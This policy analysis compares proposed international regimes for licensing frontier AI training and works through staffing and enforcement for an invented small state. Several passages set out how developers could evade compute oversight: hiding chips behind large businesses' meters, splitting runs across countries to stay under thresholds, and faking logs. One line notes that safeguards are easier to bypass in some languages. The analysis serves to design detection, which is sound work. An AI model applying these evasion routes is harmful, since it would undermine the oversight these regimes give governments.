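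An organization that both monitors AI firms for states and certifies those states' oversight would have a conflict of interest. If its monitors missed an unlicensed training run, its certifiers would have to mark a state down for relying on their own colleagues. Trager and colleagues separate the two functions, but the same governing body could elect the staff of both. An outside assessment, like the one the IMF and World Bank made of West Africa's Banking Commission, would be a useful check.

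The plan is also vague about who issues the licence. The organization could "monitor and certify" companies for a state, which might mean that it decides which companies get a licence, even if the state formally issues it.

The plan suits host states less well when the applicants are foreign, because Trager and colleagues expect a company's home state to impose the penalties. Malaysia could ask the organization to monitor a data centre in Johor Bahru, but if the developer's engineers, code and records were in California, the organization would need American cooperation to get access to them.

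### What a state would save

Trager and colleagues expect a shared international monitoring body to save money because a state would not have to set up its own technical agency, update it as standards changed, or defend it against hackers. Certifying the state might also cost less. They give no figures, but a rough calculation suggests that the savings could be large.

Suppose that ten states each receive one frontier AI licensing application every two years, and that each application takes two person-years to assess, as much as Apollo Research's limited pilot at OpenAI took. Together, the ten states would have enough work for ten people. If each state kept its own team of six, they would employ 60 people, who would be busy for a sixth of their time.

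Other governments might also trust an outside inspector more. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its work to lift inspections and noted that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift would be less credible.

The organization would also help states that wanted their own regulator by lending them experts, advising them on good practice and finding partner countries to assist, much as ICAO did for Kyrgyzstan. Established AI regulators could also exchange technical staff with newer ones, once their countries had decided which information was safe to share.

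### Trade as the incentive

Certified states would refuse products made with AI from uncertified states, so a company that trained a model in Malaysia might be unable to sell it in its main markets if Malaysia were uncertified. The company would then press the Malaysian government to qualify, as airlines press governments that fail the FAA's assessment. The government could qualify quickly by asking the organization to monitor companies on its behalf.

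A state that punishes another for breaking an agreement usually suffers some harm itself, so each state prefers that others do the punishing. To avoid this, Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states that have written the trade restrictions into their own law. The restrictions would then apply automatically to any state that lost its certificate, unless the others agreed to waive them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the system could collapse if one or two large markets left and others followed.

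Supporters of trade restrictions cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that those linked to trade or finance did better. The comparison may overstate the effect of trade measures, since governments tend to sign trade agreements they already want to keep. Trade law is probably not an obstacle, because its exceptions for safety and national security allow restrictions that are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. Checking imports would be harder, because software crosses borders without passing through customs and a finished product rarely shows which model helped to design it.

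### Four other designs

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for governments to build the expertise inside each country by turning their AI safety institutes into independent licensing authorities. A developer would need a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and another to build applications on a licensed model. A data centre would need a licence if it could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, the top speed of about 100 H100 chips. Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold ten times as high. The regulator could revoke licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal cases.

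ControlAI's proposal to convert an existing institute into a regulator makes it clear who decides, but most countries have no such institute. ControlAI does not explain how they would get one, what a regulator would cost or how many people it would need.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly. National safety institutes would start by testing models and comparing their results. Governments would then agree on common standards at AI summits, and the agency would monitor companies remotely before it sent inspectors to any data centre. National regulators would still decide whether a company could train or release a model. Belfield also suggests that the institutes specialise, for example with one studying how models work internally and another biological risks.

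The agency would also help countries gain skills and computing power for using AI, but a licensing authority needs rather different skills and resources. A separate agreement would stop members from exporting the most advanced chips to states that did not comply. Belfield expects this pressure to last because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile them, and because many of the steps in making them have only one to three suppliers each.

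Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, safety institutes would set the compute threshold, test models during development and judge the risk. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the company pause. Accredited private firms could audit the company's security and management, and an international body might carry out inspections. The recommendations do not settle what would happen if two institutes disagreed.

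These proposals also leave out states without an institute, although Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal by Marta Ziosi and colleagues for regional institutes to support such states. Ziosi and colleagues think an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own jurisdiction, so institutes would have to accept one another's results. A host state without an institute might then have the right to look inside a model but nobody able to do it.

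The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI considers AI that surpasses humans at all mental tasks a threat to human survival. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, with a few exceptions, so it would forbid frontier AI instead of licensing it. Runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need a permit, which either American or Chinese inspectors could refuse. The developer would submit its code and data, and inspectors from both countries would visit the site.

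The inspectors would mainly check the size of the training run and whether it used only approved techniques. That is easier than judging whether a frontier model is safe, so the draft is more useful for organising inspections than for assessing models.

Verification is central to the proposal because the United States and China don't trust each other. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Each state would submit a register of these chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. These rules would affect universities and small companies in many countries that will never host a frontier data centre.

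An international Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring, sparing small states much of the technical work. But each state would still need its own agency to keep in touch with AI researchers and punish those who did forbidden research. The article requiring this agency does not cover how a poor country would pay for it.

| Design | Who inspects | Who decides | Who pays for the shared work | Help for a state with no regulator |
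|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | The state, or the organization on request | The organization certifies states; states punish companies | Not stated | Monitoring, advice and experts on loan |
| ControlAI | National regulator | National regulator and its safety board | Not stated | None described |
| Belfield | National bodies, later also the agency | National regulators; member states control chip exports | Not stated | Skills and computing power |
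| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes, private auditors, perhaps an international body | Institutes judge the risk; states enforce | Not stated | None in the recommended treaty |
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors, with the Technical Body | The United States and China | The United States and China | Coordinated monitoring |

Only Scher and colleagues say who would pay for the body. Members of an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would fund its regular budget. Small states outside the council would owe no contributions to that budget, so they could not fall behind on them the way members of Africa's regional aviation bodies have. They would also have no vote on the rules for their own data centres.

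### Secrets

Inspectors who understand a model well enough to judge it may also learn how to build one. Trager and colleagues mention suspicions that some countries used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. In AI, a rival might gain a great deal from learning a method that made training ten times more efficient.

The proposers accept that secrets would probably leak if an international body inspected the most advanced AI companies itself. Their main safeguard is to keep the body's inspectors away from those companies. They expect the companies to be in countries with capable regulators, which would tell the body no more than necessary.

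That safeguard would not work if OpenAI or Anthropic trained a frontier model in a small host state, because the monitors would have to examine one of the leading developers. The host could divide the work, with the organization counting the chips and checking the computing logs while the developer's home state tested the model and reported its conclusions. But the host would then depend on a government that may want its own company to succeed.

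Trager and colleagues think rules like the IAEA's for handling member states' intelligence would encourage states to share more about AI, but they expect leading states to withhold some information. The IAEA began using such intelligence in the 1990s, after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. To protect it, the agency limited access to a few employees, had staff sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. Governments could also brief its director general privately.

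Belfield proposes that the inspectors collect less information. An auditor could send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the chip's computations. Inspectors could then limit their visits to checking a few racks for tampering.

Scher and colleagues doubt that remote checks are ready, because they think chip owners could probably get around today's versions. They cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Remote checks also can't show whether an authorised model is dangerous, so a licensing authority would still need someone to test it.

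Under one draft proposal, the Technical Body's staff would get supervised access to code and data, and inspectors could not take data off site. However, the Technical Body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. This might reassure each government about the other, but a French developer would have to reveal its methods to the home states of its main competitors.

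### Refusing inspectors

Powerful states have often kept foreign inspectors out. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections hindered arms control agreements during the Cold War. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but governments did not settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

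Trager and colleagues' proposal avoids much of this problem by letting large states inspect their own companies. The organization would assess only the national regulator, so the United States and China would have less reason to stay out. But foreign inspectors would then enter data centres only in states that could not inspect their own, and some governments may find this unequal treatment humiliating.

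A developer's home state could also obstruct inspections in other countries. American companies already need an export licence to share certain controlled technologies with foreigners, as Scher and colleagues explain. If the US government applied this rule to a frontier model's code, the developer could not show the code to international monitors in Malaysia without a licence.

Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. A host state that joined such an agency might struggle to get a Chinese developer to cooperate. Belfield also warns that large chip importers without effective AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent losing access to advanced chips.

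Scher and colleagues try to attract the United States and China by giving them control. Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The two would still watch each other with satellites and spies. Other states would have no veto and would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

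### Dependence and scarce experts

A government that uses the monitoring service might never develop its own regulator. It would have little reason to train staff, especially if certification cost less for states that relied on the organization. Unlike ICAO's missions to Kyrgyzstan, a monitoring service could continue indefinitely.

Permanent dependence on the international body may be sensible for a state with one data centre, as it is for countries that rely on others to approve aircraft designs. The state would still need a few people who could question the body's reports, and they could learn how by joining its inspections.

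Client states would also need a say in how the organization is run. Trager and colleagues want its board to include states without frontier AI, but they consider reserving some seats for the most advanced states, as the IAEA does, because powerful states might otherwise stay away.

An international body would have to hire from the same small group of experts as national regulators. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. An international team of 100 would equal 2% of that number, while twenty national teams of 30 would equal 12%. Although a shared team would need fewer people in total, it could still harm a small country by hiring the only two AI engineers in its ministry.

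Secondments would reduce that harm because the experts would return home with more experience, but this would not help countries that have no experts to send. Trager and colleagues also suggest limited terms and regional quotas for the organization's staff. These rules might lead more governments to trust the organization, but they would make recruitment harder.

According to Scholefield and colleagues, Akash Wasil and colleagues argue that an international AI research project could attract technical talent to the bodies that oversee a treaty. Many researchers would probably prefer research to checking compliance. But if the same body developed and inspected AI, it might be reluctant to find fault with its own methods.

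### What governments have begun

So far, governments have mostly created bodies that study AI or discussed ways to help countries use it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the panel as a possible source of shared evidence for governments if it can balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

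The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, shortly before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. A licensing authority would have the same problem with each new model, and it could not use the panel's general assessments to decide whether to approve one.

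In November the panel published a brief on AI capacity, by which it mainly meant the ability to benefit from AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel advised countries that they can use existing systems or adapt openly available models instead of building frontier models. The panel also found that data brings the most reusable benefits but attracts the least investment. A country that followed this advice could avoid most of the work of licensing frontier AI, unless it wanted to host large data centres for foreign companies.

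The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* says that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that people can bypass its safeguards more easily in some of them. Countries can check for both problems with tests developed by native speakers. A small state could contribute such tests to a licence assessment even if it had to leave the rest to foreign experts.

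The brief came out just before the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN co-hosted on 23 November. Earlier AI summits took place in much larger countries, including Britain, South Korea and France. A Caribbean summit may draw more attention to small states' needs, but those states would still have to find inspectors.

Funding proposals have also concentrated on access to AI. In September 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to give poorer countries computing power, data and skills. The same month, UN members asked the secretary-general to develop voluntary ways of paying for AI capacity. Belfield describes similar ideas from a French government commission, including a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. More local computing and training might eventually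 produce people who could work for a regulator, but their salaries would still need funding.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to spread AI's benefits and coordinate rules, rather than as an inspectorate. It could be useful to a host state with Chinese customers if it later offered technical help, but American companies would probably not show it their unreleased models.

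Cooperation between safety institutes is closer to the monitoring that a licensing authority needs. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could start the International AI Organization and let others join later. Negotiations can be quick. In 1944, 52 governments agreed on the Chicago Convention on aviation in about a month, but ICAO, the body it created, began its audits only 55 years later.

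## Worked example: one data centre in a state with no AI regulator

Marenia is an invented country of one million people. Its national income is $8 billion a year, its government spends $2 billion, and none of its officials has ever tested an AI model. A foreign property company has built a data centre there with the computing power of 20,000 H100 chips and leased it to an AI developer from a third country. The developer wants to train a model for 100 days. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. Marenia has joined a treaty that requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations. These figures are illustrative, as are all the staff numbers, costs and odds given for Marenia and its neighbours.

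*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed treaties, four of which set thresholds. Two of the four would license Marenia's run, because they license runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations and ban larger ones. The other two would ban it outright.

The data centre would draw about 32 megawatts (MW), as much as 26,000 American homes, according to estimates in Parshall (2026), *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. It might cost about $2.1 billion, more than Marenia's government spends in a year. That figure is scaled down from an estimate in Ritz (2026), *Can Mongolia Support a 100MW AI Data Center?*, which puts the cost of a 100 MW site with its own power supply at $6.7 billion.

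Mongolia is considering a law that would make licensing very difficult. The Government of Mongolia's *Prime Minister N. Uchral visits Dalian Industrial Park data center* (2026) presents the draft as a way to give investors more legal certainty. In the translation Ritz quotes, Mongolian authorities could not inspect, seize or suspend a foreign data centre, and its owner would pay the state for this guarantee. The state would thus give up the powers a licensing authority needs most. But the draft makes an exception for international agreements, so a treaty might still let inspectors in. The draft would also give public bodies and researchers free use of some of the data centre's computing power, which a regulator could use to test models.

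### Who would do each task

Marenia could build its own regulator, share one with seven similar states, rely on the developer's home state, ask an international body to monitor the company, or refuse all such licences. In the table, the shared and foreign bodies advise, and Marenia signs the licence.

| Task | Own regulator | Shared body | Home state | International body | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
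| Finding projects | Marenia | Shared body, using Marenia's records | Marenia | Marenia, with help | Marenia |
| Checking the computation | Marenia | Shared body | Home state reads the logs, Marenia counts the chips | International body | Marenia confirms that nobody is training |
| Judging security | Marenia | Shared body | Home state | International body | Not needed for a licence |
| Testing the model | Marenia | Shared body | Home state | International body | Not needed for a licence |
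| Setting conditions | Marenia | Marenia, on advice | Marenia, on advice | Marenia, on advice | One ban for everyone |
| Inspecting | Marenia | Shared body | Marenia at the data centre, home state at headquarters | International body | Marenia |
| Suspending or punishing | Marenia | Marenia | Both states | Marenia | Marenia |

Under every arrangement, Marenia needs a law that lets it stop the data centre and an official willing to use it.

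### A regulator of its own

Suppose a competent regulator needs 40 core specialists to test models, check security and maintain the tools, plus five staff for each data centre. With one data centre, Marenia would need 45 people. At $200,000 a post, they would cost $9 million a year, or 0.45% of government spending. Marenia could probably afford this, but it would have to recruit nearly all the specialists abroad. They would have little to do between applications, and the best would probably leave.

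The developer would also be in a hurry. Chips and their servers make up almost half of Ritz's estimate, so Marenia's data centre would contain about $1 billion of them. If they lost their value evenly over five years, a six-month delay would cost about $100 million, eleven times the regulator's annual budget. The most likely failure is that an inexperienced regulator approves an application it doesn't understand because the government wants the project to start.

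But a credible regulator could help Marenia win business. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in computing power among 85 countries. Production costs differed by only 12–20%, since chips cost much the same everywhere, and modest problems with regulation, finance or trust could cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. Lokshin concludes that the main obstacle for developing countries is weak institutional credibility, including unstable regulation. A licence with a fixed deadline and published criteria might therefore attract more companies than a promise never to inspect.

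### One body for eight states

Now suppose that Marenia and seven similar neighbours each have one data centre. Eight separate regulators would need 8 × (40 + 5) = 360 posts. A shared body would need one core of 40, five people for each of the eight sites, and two liaison staff in each state to handle its records and explain the body's reports to ministers:

*40 + (8 × 5) + (8 × 2) = 96 posts*

Divided equally, that is 12 posts or $2.4 million per state, about a quarter of the cost of a separate regulator.

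If three states stopped paying, as members of Africa's aviation bodies often have, the other five would fund 60 posts. The core would take 40 of them, leaving 20 for site and liaison work that needs 56. The body could shrink the core instead, but then it might no longer be able to judge a model.

It could also drop the three states. It would then need 40 + 25 + 10 = 75 posts, and each remaining state would pay for 15 instead of 12. If only two members were left, each would pay for 27, still far fewer than the 45 it would need alone, so a state that wants a full regulator has no financial reason to leave. But every departure raises the cost for the remaining members, and nobody would inspect the data centres in the states that left.

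The data centre operators could pay instead, since each state's $2.4 million is only about 0.1% of what its data centre cost to build. Each operator could pay the shared body directly before the state renewed its licence.

Pooling saves less when the core is small. For *n* states with the same number of data centres each, and a core of *c* people, it saves:

*(n − 1) × c − 2n posts*

The site staff don't appear in the formula because both arrangements need the same number of them. For eight states, pooling saves 7*c* − 16 posts, so it reduces the total only if the core has at least three people.

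The number of sites matters once there are more than one core can cover. The table's assumed limit is ten data centres per core, beyond which the shared body needs another core.

| Size of each core | Data centres per state | Eight separate regulators | Shared body | Posts saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 360 | 96 | 264 |
| 10 | 1 | 120 | 66 | 54 |
| 3 | 1 | 64 | 59 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 56 | 58 | −2 |
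| 40 | 5 | 520 | 376 | 144 |
| 40 | 10 | 720 | 736 | −16 |

With ten data centres in each state, every state has enough work for a full core staff, so a shared body only adds liaison staff. Pooling can also require more staff when there are too few sites. If Marenia had the only data centre among the eight states, it could regulate the site alone with 45 people, but a shared body would need 40 + 5 + 16 = 61. The other seven states would be paying for a regulator they didn't need, though they would still have to look for unlicensed training.

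### Relying on the developer's home state

The home state's regulator may already know the developer and its models. Marenia would accept the home state's tests, count the chips on its own territory and sign the licence.

Some countries already let foreign law apply inside a data centre. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes a "data embassy" as a data centre in one country that is under another's legal control. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017. Saudi Arabia has drafted a broader law that would put some customers' data under their home country's law. According to Bird & Bird's *KSA*, foreign courts could order the production or preservation of that data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce their final orders.

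A similar law in Marenia would help the home state get training records, but it would not require the home state to test the model. Marenia would still be responsible for the licence unless the treaty let it transfer that duty.

The home state may also not want the data centre built abroad. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that American companies building AI data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax". Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his own officials. Even if the tax is never imposed, a government that opposes building abroad could delay its tests to push the company to build at home. It might instead approve a weak application to help the company compete.

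This arrangement also needs a home state that tests models in order to license them. Most frontier developers are American, and the United States has no authority that does this. If Marenia waited for an American licensing decision, there might never be one.

Trager and colleagues consider a stronger version, in which a leading AI state itself monitors companies in other countries, perhaps as a condition of selling them chips. This would suit a state that knew how to detect a danger but was unwilling to share the method. They expect this monitoring to be controversial, and it could make international certification less valuable.

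### Monitoring by an international body

If Marenia used the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose, it would need only a few staff of its own to question the monitors' reports, keep a register of data centres and prepare legal action.

The body might not consider Marenia a priority. Belfield thinks international inspections should focus on the largest clusters of chips. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has about 55 times as much computing power as Marenia's data centre, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months. Marenia's data centre could train a model far above the threshold and still be a low priority for inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to know about the large sites already. They want their proposed international body to coordinate national efforts to bring smaller sites under control, but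 Marenia has no such effort.

Even a prompt inspection could achieve nothing if the government did not act on the findings. If the monitors found that the developer had used twice the declared computation, Marenia's cabinet would have to decide whether to shut down the country's largest investment. The treaty could reduce the risk of inaction by suspending the licence automatically after a serious finding and requiring the government to give public reasons for restoring it.

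### Refusing every licence

A state that refuses all applications doesn't need anyone to judge whether a model is safe. If the treaty prohibits only unlicensed frontier training, refusing every application would comply with it. But Marenia would still have to know that nobody was training a frontier model without a licence.

Marenia might refuse the training licence but let the 20,000 chips run finished models for customers. The most obvious way to check for forbidden training would be to inspect the data centre itself. At the speed assumed above, the chips could perform 10²⁵ operations of such training in about two weeks, so an annual inspection would be almost useless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable today, but says they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

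Marenia would therefore need monitoring between visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests cameras, and checks of the building's design for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. Power readings could also help, because training and ordinary use draw electricity in different patterns over time, according to research cited by Parshall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes first excluding computers that cannot support a large training run, so that inspectors can concentrate on the rest. Refusing any data centre with more than 1,000 chips would be simpler, but Marenia would lose the investment as well as the training run.

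Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find hidden data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. They cite a classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, but it could perform 10²⁵ operations in less than ten months.

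Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. The chips run day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing. Electricity companies already look for similar patterns. Malaysia's national utility used smart meters to detect 5,133 thefts between 2021 and 2025. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each of their sites used about as much as 16 H100s. The province's utility compared the power entering each part of its network with what its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

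A careful evader would put the chips behind the meter of a large business. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the chips, and estimates that 235,000 American sites could hide a group of 16 chips. The evader would need 13 such groups to reach 10²⁵ operations within two years. Inspectors would have to make about 24,000 random visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one group, if they never missed chips at a site they visited. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

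Refusal would be easier to enforce in a small country because there are fewer places to hide chips. If Marenia had as many large electricity users per person as the United States, about 700 sites could hide 16 chips. By the same method, its inspectors would need about 70 visits a year. Only two or three businesses would be large enough to hide 2,048 chips, so the inspectors could visit them all. Marenia could perhaps manage with five people, including someone to analyse the electricity company's data.

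These estimates do not cover sites that generate their own power, a serious gap in countries where unreliable electricity leads many businesses to run generators. Chip imports would be a useful second check. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking every new chip from the factory would keep more chips from reaching hidden sites, but Marenia could not do that without help from the countries that make them.

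Refusal can also fail if a minister quietly exempts a favoured investor. Even perfect enforcement might only send the developer to a neighbouring state.

### Where aviation and banking are poor guides

Marenia's AI regulator might get one application every two years, whereas an aviation inspector may check the same type of aircraft dozens of times. A body serving eight such states would get four applications a year, enough for its staff to compare them and learn from mistakes. This favours a shared or international body over a national one.

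The applicant would also be far richer than its regulator. If it spent money as fast as Anthropic did on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, it would spend the Marenia regulator's annual budget of $9 million in about two hours. The company's home state has the best chance of controlling it. Eight small states would gain some bargaining power if each agreed to refuse any applicant that another had rejected for safety reasons. They could also make the company deposit a large sum before training started, so that they could fine it without going to a foreign court.

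Frequent changes in testing strengthen the case for a shared body. If a quarter of the core specialists spent their time replacing outdated tests, eight separate regulators would have 80 people doing much the same work, compared with 10 at a shared body. The home state's testers might be quicker still because they could see new models earlier.

The home state has an advantage on secrecy because it may already hold the developer's secrets. If one developer trained models in all eight states and each regulator had an independent 2% chance a year of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be 15%. A shared body would be a more tempting target, but even at three times a single regulator's risk, its chance of a leak would be only 6%, though that leak could reveal more. The eight states could limit the damage by keeping model files in the data centre and taking away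 only the test results.

Developers can easily avoid national thresholds because they can rent chips in several countries without sending anyone there. A developer could split Marenia's training run between eight countries, in parts of about 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and none of the parts would need a licence. Parshall finds that splitting a run between sites usually adds little computation, at least when the sites are large and well connected. The eight states could detect this if they combined their customer records, but the developer could then use a ninth. An international body would be best placed to add up the parts, particularly if every data centre had to report the same customer identity and project number.

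The last difference is that most of the harm could fall on other countries. Suppose the training run has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, spread evenly over the world's population. The expected damage is $100 million, but Marenia's share is about $12,000. If the data centre paid Marenia $20 million a year in tax, a purely selfish government would approve the run.

Pooling barely changes this calculation, because the eight states together would bear only about $100,000 of the expected damage. The United States would bear about $4 million, so even a large home state would ignore most of the harm. This is a reason to prefer an international body, but only if other countries can object to a licence. If the body only advised Marenia, the decision would stay with a government that would bear little of the damage.

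### Could AI tools replace some of the staff?

AI could probably do some of a regulator's work, such as searching computing logs for missing hours, comparing a safety report with the test data, or picking out unusual customers in electricity records. Parshall had AI write the appendices and most of the footnotes of the paper on hidden data centres, and described the result as "claudeslop" that contains many useful technical details. A regulator would want someone to check such details before relying on them in court.

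If AI tools let four specialists do the work of 40, eight separate regulators would need 72 posts and a shared body 60. Pooling would save 12 posts instead of 264. Better tools could therefore make a national regulator practical for Marenia and weaken the main financial argument for sharing one. They would not help the regulator get access to the model or enforce a penalty.

The regulator would also have to decide whose tools to trust. The most capable models come from companies that would be applying for licences, and sending one company's confidential files to another's model would be unacceptable. An open-weight model running on the regulator's own computers would avoid that, though it might miss more. If all eight states used the same model, they could all make the same mistake.

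Before using an AI tool, the regulator could test it on old logs and reports in which an outside expert had planted errors. It should repeat the test whenever the tool changed, and have people read a random sample of the applications in which the tool had found no problems. The developer might also use AI to write a more persuasive safety case or produce convincing false logs, so inspectors would still have to visit the data centre and compare the records with the machines.
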